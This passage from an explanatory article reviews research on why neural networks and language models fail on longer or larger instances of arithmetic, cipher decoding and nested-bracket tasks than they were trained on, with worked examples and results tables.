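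Under this account, a model writing the first digit of 147 + 255 adds 1 and 2, then checks the tens. The tens total 9, so the carry could be 0 or 1, and the model guesses. The correct digit is 4, but the model writes 3 half the time. With 147 + 293, the tens total 13, so a carry is certain and the model gets the digit right.

To test this, the researchers wrote five sets of 100 three-digit sums, and what separates the easy sets from the hard ones is informative:

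| Kind of sum | Example | Is one digit of lookahead enough for the first digit? | Result for Mistral and Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | yes | succeeded |
| Units carry, but only into the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | yes | succeeded |
| Tens carry by themselves | 252 + 163 = 415 | yes | succeeded |
| Units carry through the tens | 246 + 155 = 401 | no | often failed |
| Tens total nine, but no carry arrives | 256 + 142 = 398 | no | often failed |

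The last kind contains no carry. It is hard because the tens column is ambiguous until the model has processed the units. The difficulty therefore comes from a run of columns that total nine, whether or not a carry passes through them, which makes "long carry" a slightly misleading name.

Llama-3 reads and writes digits in groups of three, so Baeumel and colleagues tested it on six-digit sums, whose answers it must write in two pieces. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when the hundreds digits added up to nine and a carry from the tens caused a carry into the thousands, as in 111,382 + 111,634. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict upcoming answer digits from the internal activity of Mistral and Gemma as those models wrote the first digit. At every layer, the probes identified the units digit less than 24% of the time, compared with about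 10% by chance.

The match in overall accuracy is weaker evidence for one-digit lookahead than the five sets of sums. The researchers predict 97.4% accuracy on the first digit, close to what Mistral and Gemma achieved, but only by treating the 19 possible totals of the tens digits as equally likely. Two random digits total nine one time in ten, so guessing at random whether there is a carry in those cases gives about 95% accuracy, and always guessing no carry gives about 96%. Gemma scored 97% with no worked example in its prompt and 98% with one, which is more than a strict one-digit lookahead allows, so it probably uses information from the units on some problems.

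The account predicts more errors when more numbers are added together. With four numbers, the carry into a column can be anything from 0 to 3, so the carry out is uncertain when the column's own digits sum to within three of the next multiple of ten. For random digits this happens 30% of the time, compared with 10% for two numbers. Mistral and Gemma became less accurate on the first digit as the number of operands rose to eleven, roughly as predicted, although with eight or more they did somewhat worse than the lookahead limit alone explains.

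### Failures that need no long carry

In a very small model, long runs of nines are only part of the reason that direct answers fail on longer sums. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained tiny transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which include all 200 column states, and tested them on three-digit sums. The models wrote the leading digit first, with no intermediate steps. They failed for four reasons, and each of the last three became visible only after Shintani had reduced the one before it.

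One problem is layout. A model that got 92% of sums right when they were written like 49+07=056 got 0.08% right when the same numbers had an extra zero in front, as in 049+007=0056. The digits, carries and answer were the same, and only their positions in the text differed. Other ways of encoding position helped the model get more individual characters right, but whole-answer accuracy stayed near zero. Including the longer layout in training raised accuracy on it to 44% but lowered accuracy on the original layout to 59%.

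The second reason is that a model can treat the hundreds digit as a flag for a carry. In a sum of two numbers below 100, the hundreds digit is 1 when the tens carry and 0 otherwise, so this rule fits all 10,000 training examples. In 289 + 173 = 462, however, the flag gives 1 where the correct digit is 4. Shintani found that the models strongly favored the flag digit over the correct one, and extra copies of familiar sums did not change this. Training examples aimed at the hundreds place reversed this, but whole-answer accuracy only rose from about zero to between 2.5% and 4.5%.

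Most of the remaining errors came from failing to combine correct upper and lower digits in the same answer. After the carry repair, a model got the top two digits right in 56% to 69% of sums with no carry into the thousands, but in those cases it rarely got both lower digits right as well. Training examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones raised whole-answer accuracy to between 54% and 70%, compared with 31% to 42% for a control with the same amount of extra data. When a slightly larger model got the top digits right, nearly all its remaining errors were in the tens digit alone. That digit tended to be too low when the tens did not carry and too high when they did. Training examples aimed at this error raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%.

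All of these failures can occur with carries short enough to fit in a three-digit sum. The model in Shintani's main experiments has a single layer, so larger models may not go through the same sequence of stages. The more general lesson comes from the hundreds-place flag, a wrong rule that no amount of two-digit training could have exposed.

### Longer carries are not always harder

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, at three stages of its later training. The model answered sums of two, four and six digits both directly and with a chain of thought. Accuracy fell from at least 97.7% at two digits to between 60% and 73% at six. Among sums with the same number of digits, accuracy did not fall steadily as the longest run of carries grew. A steady fall would be expected if long carries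 were difficult in themselves.

Sums in which a carry ran across every digit were the easiest group, with 96.8% to 100% accuracy. The hardest group, with 65.6% to 73.8% accuracy, was "carry distractors", which contain digit patterns that suggest a carry but have no long carry chain.

Part of the explanation is probably that there were only 16 long-chain sums at each length, and that sums such as 9,999 + 1 have memorable answers. That sum was the only four-digit test problem that appeared in the public data for the model's later training, and none of the six-digit test problems appeared there. Dalton did not search the much larger body of text from the model's initial training.

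His data record the longest run of consecutive columns that carry, but a column can carry without help from its neighbour. In 777 + 666, all three columns carry, yet the leading 1 depends only on 7 + 6. Such a run is not difficult for a model that looks one digit ahead. The distractors, however, may be the ambiguous columns that were hard for Mistral and Gemma even when no carry arrived. The description of the distractors is too brief to settle this, and the published breakdowns combine direct answers with chains of thought, though the two face different demands.

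### The size of the step decides whether a carry is unfamiliar

A long carry is an unfamiliar input only if a single step has to resolve all of it. In a direct answer to 55,555 + 44,448, the step that writes the leading digit has to deal with five columns at once. A column-by-column chain of thought deals with them one at a time:

| Column, from the right | Digits | Carry in | Write | Carry out |
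|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 8 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5, 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5, 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 5, 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5, 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last carry becomes the leading 1. Four of the five rows have the same state, which two-digit sums already cover. In a carry through fifty columns, each column would have that state or one of the nine others whose digits total nine. The state doesn't show how far the carry has travelled, and the step rule doesn't use that information. Similarly, Kaiser and Sutskever note that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can add binary numbers of any length if it receives matching pairs of bits, lowest first, since it only has to remember the carry. They considered this version too easy, so they gave the Neural GPU the two numbers one after the other.

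Between one column and the whole sum there are intermediate sizes, and the cost of a larger step rises quickly. Suppose a training set contains 100,000 steps with random digits, as many as the sums on which Nye and colleagues trained their scratchpad models:

| Columns handled in one step | Possible states | Chance that every column totals nine | Expected number in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
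| 1 | 200 | 1 in 10 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2 million | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 6 | 2 trillion | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 |
| 10 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 10 billion | 0.00001 |

With three columns, the training set can contain at most 5% of the possible states, but it still has plenty of examples where the carry passes all the way through. With six, it most likely has no such examples. The model would then need to have learned the rule inside the step from shorter runs, something most of the Neural GPUs failed to do.

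A chain of thought can still contain large steps. A model working on a word problem may write 555,555 + 444,448 = 1,000,003 as one line of its reasoning. If it writes the total from left to right with no working, that line contains the same long carry as a direct answer, and the model's accuracy depends on how well it does six-column addition in one step. Whether a trace "shows its work" is a poor guide to coverage unless one also checks how much computation each line requires.

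Small steps also help only if the model reads the carry it wrote. Dalton tested this on 51 four-digit sums by blocking the model's access to parts of its own working and letting it continue. Blocking the line that used a carry changed the digit in that column about as often as blocking a random line. When he also blocked the line before it, where the carry usually first appears, the fully trained model changed the digit more often than when he blocked two random lines. This is consistent with the model taking its carries from the written text and being able to find them in more than one place. The blocking also disturbed other digits, so the effect may not come from the carry alone.

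When Dalton asked Olmo-3 to write its answers from the units upwards, accuracy fell at all three stages of training, from 81.6% to 22.7% at the earliest and from 85.9% to 56.9% at the last. The two conditions used different sums, so some of the gap may be chance, but probably not all of it. Writing in this order should make carries easier, because each digit needs only its own column and one carry. But people almost never write numbers backwards, so the model had probably seen little text in that form, and for this model the unfamiliar format hurt accuracy more than the easier carries helped.

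## What happens when the numbers inside a step get larger?

When two numbers are added by hand, each column involves only two digits and a carry, however long the numbers are. Many other procedures pass an entire number from each step to the next, and that number grows with the problem. The rule stays the same, but the steps of a hard instance contain values that no easy instance produces.

The chain that Zhang and colleagues use for 7 · 26 can be extended to show this. It multiplies 7 by the leading digit, multiplies the result by ten, and adds the product of 7 and the next digit. Repeating these operations handles a number of any length. For 7 · 48,263 the work looks like this:

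| Next digit | 7 × digit | 10 × old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | – | 28 |
| 8 | 56 | 280 | 336 |
| 2 | 14 | 3,360 | 3,374 |
| 6 | 42 | 33,740 | 33,782 |
| 3 | 21 | 337,820 | 337,841 |

Every entry in the "7 × digit" column comes from the ordinary multiplication table, but the totals soon leave familiar ground. One digit times a two-digit number is at most 9 · 99 = 891, so a model that has practised only on such short multiplications has never met these questions:

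- 10 · 336 and 3,360 + 14
- 10 · 3,374 and 33,740 + 42
- 10 · 33,782 and 337,820 + 21

That makes six of the 13 questions in the chain new. If 48,263 were extended to fifty digits, 96 of the 148 questions would be new. Zhang and colleagues' illustration avoids this difficulty because its training data includes additions with no limit on their size.

In the coverage bound, δ is then about 0.65, and every hard instance contains unfamiliar steps. A test on random sums can miss long carries because they are so rare, but any test on long multiplications of this kind will include large totals.

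The same is true of adding up a list. Ten single digits total at most 90. A hundred random digits total about 450, and the running total passes 90 after about twenty additions, so most of the steps involve a total that no list of ten digits could produce.

Numbers can also grow in shortest-path searches. The Bellman–Ford procedure keeps the length of the best route found so far to each point in a network. It updates that length by taking the minimum, over all neighbours, of the neighbour's distance plus the length of the connecting edge. Distances add up along a route, so larger networks can produce larger distances even if every edge is as short as before. Larger networks also need more labels, and although these are only names, a model trained on twenty-point networks has never seen a point labelled 57.

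Splitting the additions into columns removes much of the problem, but not always all of it, because the carries can still grow. Multiplying two long numbers on paper gives one partial product for each digit of the lower number, and adding *k* of these rows can produce a carry as large as *k* − 1. With three-digit numbers, the carry in the final addition never exceeds 2, but squaring 999,999,999,999 produces a carry of 11.

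### How the network receives the number

Whether 33,782 causes trouble depends on how the network represents it. The simplest representation is a one-hot code, a list with one slot for every possible value, holding 1 in the slot for the current value and 0 everywhere else. Training changes each weight in proportion to the input that passes through it. If no training example has a total of 336, the slot for 336 is always 0, and the examples never change the weights attached to it. When 336 appears, the network's response depends on weights that are more or less random. The code also doesn't indicate that 336 comes after 335.

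Language models treat tokens this way, with one learned vector for each. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that nothing in the design places the vector for 10 near the vector for 11. Training on text can create this structure, but unevenly. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that errors in addition and subtraction often involved numbers whose vectors a probe could not decode, and that adjusting number vectors to fit the pattern of the others improved the arithmetic.

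A network can also receive the number as a scalar, a single input that takes the value 336. This leaves no empty slot, so the result depends on how the network behaves beyond its training range. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Far enough from the origin in any one direction, each unit stays either on or off, so the network's output becomes a straight line. This follows from the design, but Xu and colleagues also found that it happens almost immediately outside the training range, where straight lines fitted to the predictions always had an R² above 0.99.

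Suppose such a network learns to square numbers between −2 and 2, and outside that range continues in a straight line with the slope the curve has at the edge. The slope at 2 is 4, so at 10 the network predicts 4 + 4 · 8 = 36 instead of 100.

Networks handle linear functions much better. Xu and colleagues proved that, for an idealised, infinitely wide network, 2*d* well-chosen examples are enough to learn a linear function of *d* inputs exactly for all inputs. For the sum of two numbers, the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) suffice. Ordinary training data is enough if it covers every direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues found much larger errors outside the training range when they held one input constant or kept some inputs to a single sign.

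This suggests how to build a network for the shortest-path step. Adding a distance to an edge length is linear but taking a minimum isn't, so Xu and colleagues built the minimum into the architecture and left the network to learn only the addition. This version predicted well on graphs with unseen sizes, structures and edge lengths. A version that combined neighbours by summing had to learn the minimum and did badly. The two versions differed much less within the training range, so a test on familiar values would have shown little of this difference.

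Someone has to know which non-linear operation to build into the method. The method is also less useful for exact arithmetic. Xu and colleagues measured error as a percentage, and an error of 0.1% on 337,841 makes the answer wrong by about 338. The digit to write in a column also isn't a linear function of the column's total, because it drops from 9 back to 0 when the total goes from 9 to 10.

Most language models receive numbers as digits or short groups of digits. Every digit of 337,841 is familiar, so the model has a trained vector for each one and no input falls outside the range it was trained on. But the number has six places, while the short totals had at most three, so the model has to find and fill places it has never used. Models can fail badly at this, as tiny transformers did when Shintani added a leading zero to sums they could otherwise solve. Splitting an unfamiliar value into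 digits gives the model familiar symbols in an unfamiliar arrangement, which may or may not be easier.

### Small values in training, large values in the test

Researchers who train networks to carry out algorithms call success on values outside the training range "value generalization". *Tropical Attention* (2025) describes it as the clearest evidence that a model has learned the rule rather than a lookup table of the inputs it has seen.

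Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024), in *Positional Attention*, trained transformers on lists of numbers between −2 and 2, then tested them on lists from a range up to *c* times as wide. They discarded any draw whose range stayed within the training limits and kept list length fixed. The tasks were running sums, running minimums, running medians, sorting, and finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers.

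They compared a standard transformer with one whose attention depends only on position. A standard transformer determines where to read by comparing the contents of different positions, including the numbers stored there. If every number grows by a factor of *c*, the part of the attention score that comes from the numbers alone grows by *c*². Larger values therefore change where the model reads from as well as what it finds there. With positional attention, the model learns a fixed reading pattern that the numbers don't affect.

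The positional version was far more stable as the range widened. It also did better on a mixed task that involved, for example, finding the smallest value among several named categories. Categories were numbered 1 to 20 in training and 21 to 40 in the test, and the test values came from ranges up to ten times as wide as in training.

The advantage disappears when the right place to read depends on what the model has just read. Back de Luca and colleagues tested this with a task that requires looking up a symbol, then looking up whatever followed it, several times over, using symbols that never appeared in training. Both kinds of transformer did poorly. Following edges through a graph whose points have new labels is a similar task, so a fixed reading pattern probably helps more when distances grow than when the set of names grows.

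### Common and rare numbers

A large language model has seen every short number many times, so for ordinary values the issue is how often it has seen each one. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each number appears in the public training text of the open model GPT-J-6B. They then asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, and compared its accuracy on the most common and least common tenths of the first operands.

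With two worked examples in the prompt, overall accuracy was 35.9% and the gap between the two groups was 77.6 percentage points. With sixteen examples, the gap was still 73.3 points. For addition, where the model got 88% to 91% right, the gap was 15 to 17 points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in the training text.

When Razeghi and colleagues instead counted how often the first operand appeared near the correct answer, the gap for multiplication with two examples rose to 89.9 points, which looks like the model was partly recalling stored facts. One exception was converting decades to years, which only requires writing a zero after the number. With sixteen examples, the model reached 100% on this task with no gap.

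Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that a number's frequency in text causes the higher accuracy. Small and round numbers are common in text but also easier to multiply, which could explain the result instead. GPT-J was more than 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23, which is about as large, but one pair of numbers can't rule out this explanation. GPT-J also answered directly, so the result concerns the reliability of a single step, not of a whole chain.

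### The same rule with probable and improbable answers

Text tasks allow a more controlled comparison, because the rule can stay fixed while the answer varies. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that models trained to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was improbable. Its accuracy at decoding a shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, was 51% for probable answers and 13% for improbable ones.

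The wrong answers can be fluent. Given the coded form of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It decoded the same sentence perfectly with a shift of 13, which is over a hundred times more common in internet text. Comparing probable and improbable answers at the same shift bears more directly on the reduction argument, because the rule stays exactly the same, whereas going from a shift of 12 to 13 changes it slightly.

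Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, looked inside the chain. They had GPT-4 decode seven-letter strings one letter per line and write the whole word at the end. The strings ran from ordinary words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", in five groups of 100, ranked by how probable a smaller model, GPT-2, judged them. The test covered all 25 shifts, and a regression found three significant influences:

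- Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. This is what one would expect if each place moved carries some chance of error and the model can count in either direction.
- Accuracy jumped at 13, which takes the most counting of all but is by far the most common shift in text.
- Probable words did much better than improbable ones.

Prabhakar and colleagues also recorded whether the letters in the working were right and whether the final word was. Their counts for two shifts show where the probability effect arises:

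| Shift | Strings | All letters right in the working | Final word right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | most probable | 16 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| 13 | least probable | 16 of 100 | 26 of 100 |
| 4 | most probable | 26 of 100 | 53 of 100 |
| 4 | least probable | 21 of 100 | 8 of 100 |

Accuracy on the letter-by-letter steps hardly depended on whether the word was real. Nearly all the difference arose on the last line, where the model only had to join seven letters it had already written. At a shift of 4, GPT-4 got 14 of 21 improbable strings wrong even though its intermediate steps were correct. With probable words, it often wrote the right word even when the letters in its steps were wrong.

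Coverage is a plausible explanation for this. Decoding one letter has only 26 possible inputs at each shift, whereas the final line has about eight billion possible outputs, most of them nonsense. Joining the letters is simple, but that step was the most exposed to unfamiliar values. With 100 strings in each group, small differences in the letter column could be due to chance. Prabhakar and colleagues also report that, across all shifts, the final words were generally less accurate than they would have been if the letters had simply been joined.

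Final accuracy can therefore overstate or understate how reliable the steps are. For common words at a shift of 13, it greatly overstated their reliability. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that the model had memorized a mapping from code to word and could fall back on it when its intermediate steps were wrong.

### Rare, or just hard to read?

Tokenizers tend to split rare strings into more pieces, and long unfamiliar strings are harder to copy, so rarity itself may not cause the errors on rare values. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) lists tokenization and frequency as effects that any comparison of numerical answers must control for.

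In *BanglaMATH* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 80% on Bangla school problems with numbers of up to two digits and about 75% on those with five-digit numbers. Simple comparisons like this don't separate the possible causes, because larger numbers are rarer and split into more tokens, and the problems that contain them may be harder in other ways. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) scores each question by summing the logarithms of its numbers, a measure designed to combine the effects of token splitting and rarity.

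The cipher experiment has better controls. Every string had seven letters and exactly two tokens, so the improbable strings were no longer than the others. The regression controlled for the probability of the coded input, and Prabhakar and colleagues chose models strong enough to make copying errors rare. GPT-4 was also nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it was able to do the shifting itself. But the experiment did not control for how common each token is, so part of the effect could still come from poorly trained vectors for rare tokens.

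The reason a step fails on unfamiliar values may not matter much for predicting failure, because the chain breaks either way, but it matters for choosing a remedy. A better number format might fix a reading problem but would do little about a preference for familiar answers.

Another kind of experiment keeps the numbers the same and changes the text around them. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the numbers in school word problems while keeping the logic unchanged, collected the calculations that models got wrong, and asked the models to do those calculations again without the surrounding problem. The models did significantly better. The operands were identical, so their rarity can't explain the gain. The paper attributes it to models training largely on standalone arithmetic, which makes a calculation inside a paragraph unfamiliar. The size of the gain is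 hard to interpret, because if errors are partly random, models will do better on a second attempt at any set of calculations chosen because they got them wrong.

### Has the effect shrunk in reasoning models?

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, repeated some of the earlier tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. On shift ciphers, o1-preview scored 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. Both scores are far above GPT-4's 51% and 13%, but o1-preview's gap is slightly wider, at 45 points compared with 38.

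The difference between common and rare versions of a task shrank much more. At forming acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second. The difference returned when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, the model was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the answers were less probable, it decoded shift ciphers better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

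The model also produced more reasoning tokens for improbable answers and, on some tasks, for rare versions. It used far more on the second-letter acronyms, even though its accuracy was the same. Some of the effect of unfamiliarity had therefore shifted from accuracy to the length of the trace. OpenAI kept the reasoning hidden, so nobody outside the company could check whether the remaining errors arose in the letter steps or on the final line, as they had for GPT-4.

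Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the same conclusion but is less well controlled. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, did worse on nonsense words than on English ones even at a shift of 3, the well-known Caesar cipher. *CipherBank* (2025) found that every model it tested, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, made many errors when decoding names in two kinds of cipher. Names are hard to guess from context, but the benchmark has no matched set of predictable words for comparison. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that better instructions helped most on uncommon shifts and also improved weaker reasoning models such as o3-mini at its low setting.

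No one seems to have repeated the direct comparison of probable and improbable answers on the strongest models of 2026. Those models may make too few errors on seven-letter strings to show a gap in accuracy. If so, a fair test would need to use harder instances or count reasoning tokens.

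## What happens when stacks deepen and the written trace grows?

Splitting a procedure into small steps keeps the values in each step small, but it lengthens the written trace. Many procedures also set work aside and return to it later, usually by keeping it on a stack, a list in which the newest item comes off first. Nested brackets are the standard example. After "( [ {", the only closing bracket that may come next is "}", because "{" is the most recent bracket still open. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses this task with nesting of at most 4 levels, at most 8 levels and no limit. In all three versions, the correct closing bracket depends only on the most recent bracket still open.

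A transformer must work out from the text which bracket is still open, because it has no stack to take the top item from. The state is one item at any depth, but the step input grows with every bracket and every written step.

### The same calculation at depth 3 and depth 12

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested language models on nested arithmetic in which every result is a whole number from 1 to 9, so the values never grow. Here is an expression of that kind with brackets three deep. The step rule replaces the innermost bracket with its value:

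```
7 − (2 + (6 / (5 − 3)))
7 − (2 + (6 / 2))
7 − (2 + 3)
7 − 5
2
```

An expression with brackets twelve deep can contain the whole of the short one:

```
9 − (2 × (9 − (1 + (6 − (8 / (3 + (9 − (4 × (7 − (2 + (6 / (5 − 3))))))))))))
```

Its first four operations are the four above. The other nine are 4 × 2, 9 − 8, 3 + 1, 8 / 4, 6 − 2, 1 + 4, 9 − 5, 2 × 4 and 9 − 8 again, so the answer is 1. Now compare the step that turns 6 / 2 into 3 in the two cases, counting each number, operator and bracket as one token:

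| | Depth 3 | Depth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| State the rule needs | 6, /, 2 | 6, /, 2 |
| Operations still waiting after this step | 2 | 11 |
| Tokens read before writing the 3 | 31 | 130 |
| Tokens read before writing the final answer | 36 | 351 |

The trace is almost ten times as long at depth 12 as at depth 3, although the nesting is only four times as deep, because every line copies all the unfinished work. A trace that listed only the results would be shorter, but the model would then have to look up each unfinished operation in the question. To find the last one, it would look back 18 tokens at depth 3 and 63 at depth 12.

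There are only 118 ways to combine two numbers from 1 to 9 and get a whole number from 1 to 9 (36 additions, 36 subtractions, 23 multiplications and 23 divisions). Short expressions cover every step only if the model ignores the rest of the text, as with the 200 states in column addition.

Stechly and colleagues gave all 118 problems to five models, including GPT-4 and Llama3-70b, and every model got every one right. They then gave GPT-4-Turbo 1,160 expressions with between 1 and 29 operations. It solved 24% when it answered directly and 50% when the prompt contained worked examples. Adding to that prompt that every intermediate answer is a single digit raised accuracy from 50% to 69%. The benefit of the worked examples faded as the number of operations grew.

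They conclude that accumulated error can't be the cause, because the model never gets a single operation wrong. But the test presented each operation alone, so it doesn't rule out accumulated error. A step in a long expression also involves finding the innermost bracket and copying everything else, and errors in those tasks can accumulate too. The result does show that the problem is outside the arithmetic, in the part of the step that grows with depth.

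### Positions that training never reached

Attention by itself does not account for word order, so designers add a signal that encodes each token's position or its distance from other tokens. If no training text is longer than 40 tokens, the network has not been trained to use the signal for token 150.

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. They gave the transformers five position schemes, two of which had helped models extrapolate to longer text in earlier work. On reversing a string of two symbols, the best transformer got 62.3% of the output right, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations in its first layer looked similar for strings of length 40 and 50 but completely different at length 150. Delétang and colleagues suspect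 that unfamiliar position signals push the network into states it has never been in, but they did not test this by changing only the signals.

Anil and colleagues came closer to such a test with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. A scratchpad for parity goes through the bits in order and writes the parity so far, so each step needs only the last parity and the next bit, which have four possible combinations. After fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on short strings, the models failed on longer ones. Errors appeared before the scratchpad passed its trained length, in early steps that the models got right on short strings.

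The researchers then added dummy tokens so that short and long problems had the same number of tokens and the next bit to read was at a familiar distance. This helped, but the models still had serious trouble with longer strings. Anil and colleagues attributed most of this trouble to distractors, the other bits in the string that look just like the one needed for the current step.

An experiment with direct answers supports them. Every string had 30 bits, and the models were trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones and tested on strings with 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100% within the trained range and no better than guessing outside it, even though every position in the test strings was familiar. The models had apparently learned to count the ones all at once and compare the count with memorized thresholds.

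### Attention that spreads over more items

Attention assigns each item a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the right item scores *s* points above *n* − 1 others, which all score the same. Its weight is then

eˢ / (eˢ + *n* − 1)

With a margin of *s* = 5, the right item gets 95.5% of the weight among 8 items, 60% among 100 and 13% among 1,000. At 1,000 items, the network reads a blend made up mostly of wrong items. A margin of about 7.7 would restore 95.5% among 100 items, but training on eight items does little to widen a margin that already works.

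*Neural Execution Engines* (Yan, Swersky and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar failure in sorting. A transformer was trained on lists of up to eight numbers to carry out selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and appends it to the sorted list. Training included every intermediate stage, so the network learned the step itself. It sorted lists of eight reasonably well, but it sorted fewer than 10% of lists of 100 correctly. Changes such as writing the numbers in binary raised accuracy on short lists, but accuracy still fell on longer ones.

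Yan and colleagues plotted the attention weights and found that the network focused clearly on the first few numbers it had to output. The weights blurred after about eight outputs, and the network often repeated a number. The formula above can't fully explain this, because the unsorted list was just as long at the first step as at the last. The partly sorted answer had grown, though, and the network needed it to tell which numbers were left.

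Yan and colleagues addressed this with a learned mask that hides the numbers already sorted. After each step, a small extra network updates the mask using the position of the number just chosen. The transformer then only has to find the smallest number still visible, and they report that this allowed it to learn larger scores and sharper attention. After training on lists of eight, it sorted lists of 100 without error. Similar networks ran merge sort, a shortest-path algorithm and a minimum-spanning-tree algorithm on inputs of size 100 with at least 99.98% accuracy.

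The mask brings each step's input closer to the state that the rule needs. The match is incomplete because the first step still takes in 100 numbers, while training examples had at most eight, so some of the gain must come from the sharper attention. Yan and colleagues also supplied the algorithm and its intermediate stages, so the network did not have to learn that sorting needs a record of which numbers remain.

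### Hidden states that drift

Recurrent networks read a text one symbol at a time and carry a hidden state, a list of numbers, from each symbol to the next. Small inaccuracies in that state can build up. For example, a network might track depth by adding 0.98 for each opening bracket when it should add 1. At depth 12 it holds 11.76, which rounds to the right answer, but at depth 30 it holds 29.4, which rounds to 29. Training at depths up to 12 would not reveal the fault. Delétang and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly with length even in networks that had learned the right procedure, and they attribute this to errors of this sort. A recursive program can prevent the build-up by resetting the hidden state at each call.

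A transformer can reread the text at every token, so it doesn't depend on carrying one state throughout. Its activations still change as the text grows, as they did with the strings of length 150.

The same experiments included a recurrent network with a stack attached. It could push an item, pop one or do nothing, and it saw only the top of the stack. Scores on three tasks that require a stack show how much this helped:

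| Task | Guessing | Transformer | LSTM (a recurrent network) | Recurrent network with a stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 50% | 62.3% | 60.9% | 100% |
| Carrying out stack operations | 50% | 57.5% | 59.1% | 100% |
| Arithmetic with nested brackets | 20% | 32.5% | 59.2% | 96.1% |

The arithmetic task keeps only remainders, so the values stay small at any depth. Delétang and colleagues found that the stack network pushed its last result when a bracket opened and popped it when the bracket closed. At each step, its input was the current symbol, its own state and the top of the stack, none of which grows with depth. The figures are the best of ten training runs because the aim was to test whether a network could learn the rule at all. None of these networks wrote intermediate steps and read them back, so the poor transformer scores are for direct answers.

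### Depth and length are different kinds of difficulty

A string of brackets can get longer without nesting more deeply. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) trains on bracket strings of at most 40 tokens and tests on strings of up to 2,560 whose nesting never exceeds five levels, so only the length changes. There is reason to expect greater depth to be harder for a transformer. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a construction that matches and cancels pairs of brackets in rounds, with one round for each level of nesting. With this construction, a network whose layers have room for only four rounds leaves brackets unmatched at depth 12, however short the string.

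Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, tested the effects of length and depth separately. They trained transformers with about a million parameters to read a bracket string and output the chain of opening brackets that leads to its deepest point. Models that saw only strings of 32 pairs with a depth of 16 got 99.8% right on new strings of that kind. They got 34.9% on strings of other lengths with the same depth, and 0% on strings of other depths with the same length. Anil and colleagues had found something similar with short programs that set one variable from another. Their models could handle programs with more lines than those in training, as long as the longest chain of dependencies was no longer than in training.

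Training on many depths helped a great deal. When Valle and Reid tested on depths between those used in training, accuracy was 80% to 99% for direct answers and 95% to 99% with a written trace. The trace removes one bracket pair at a time, starting with the shallowest, until only the answer remains. Replacing its contents with dots brought accuracy below 10%, so the model was using what the trace contained.

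The models did much worse at depths outside the trained range. On strings deeper than any in training, accuracy was 50.9% without a trace and 66.7% with one. On shallower strings, the trace lowered accuracy from 39.6% to 21.6%. Shallower strings need more removals, so their traces were longer than any the models had trained on. For example, a string of 32 pairs needs 24 removals if it is 8 deep but only 8 if it is 24 deep. In this task, extending the trace beyond its trained length reduced accuracy more than nesting beyond the trained depth.

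*MapFormer* (2025) lets a network move its position forwards or backwards depending on the token it reads. The network can then imitate a stack by moving one place forward at an opening bracket and one place back at a closing bracket. After training on strings of 32 tokens with a depth of 4, a single-layer version generalized to longer and deeper strings better than a standard two-layer transformer.

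### Short examples, taller stacks

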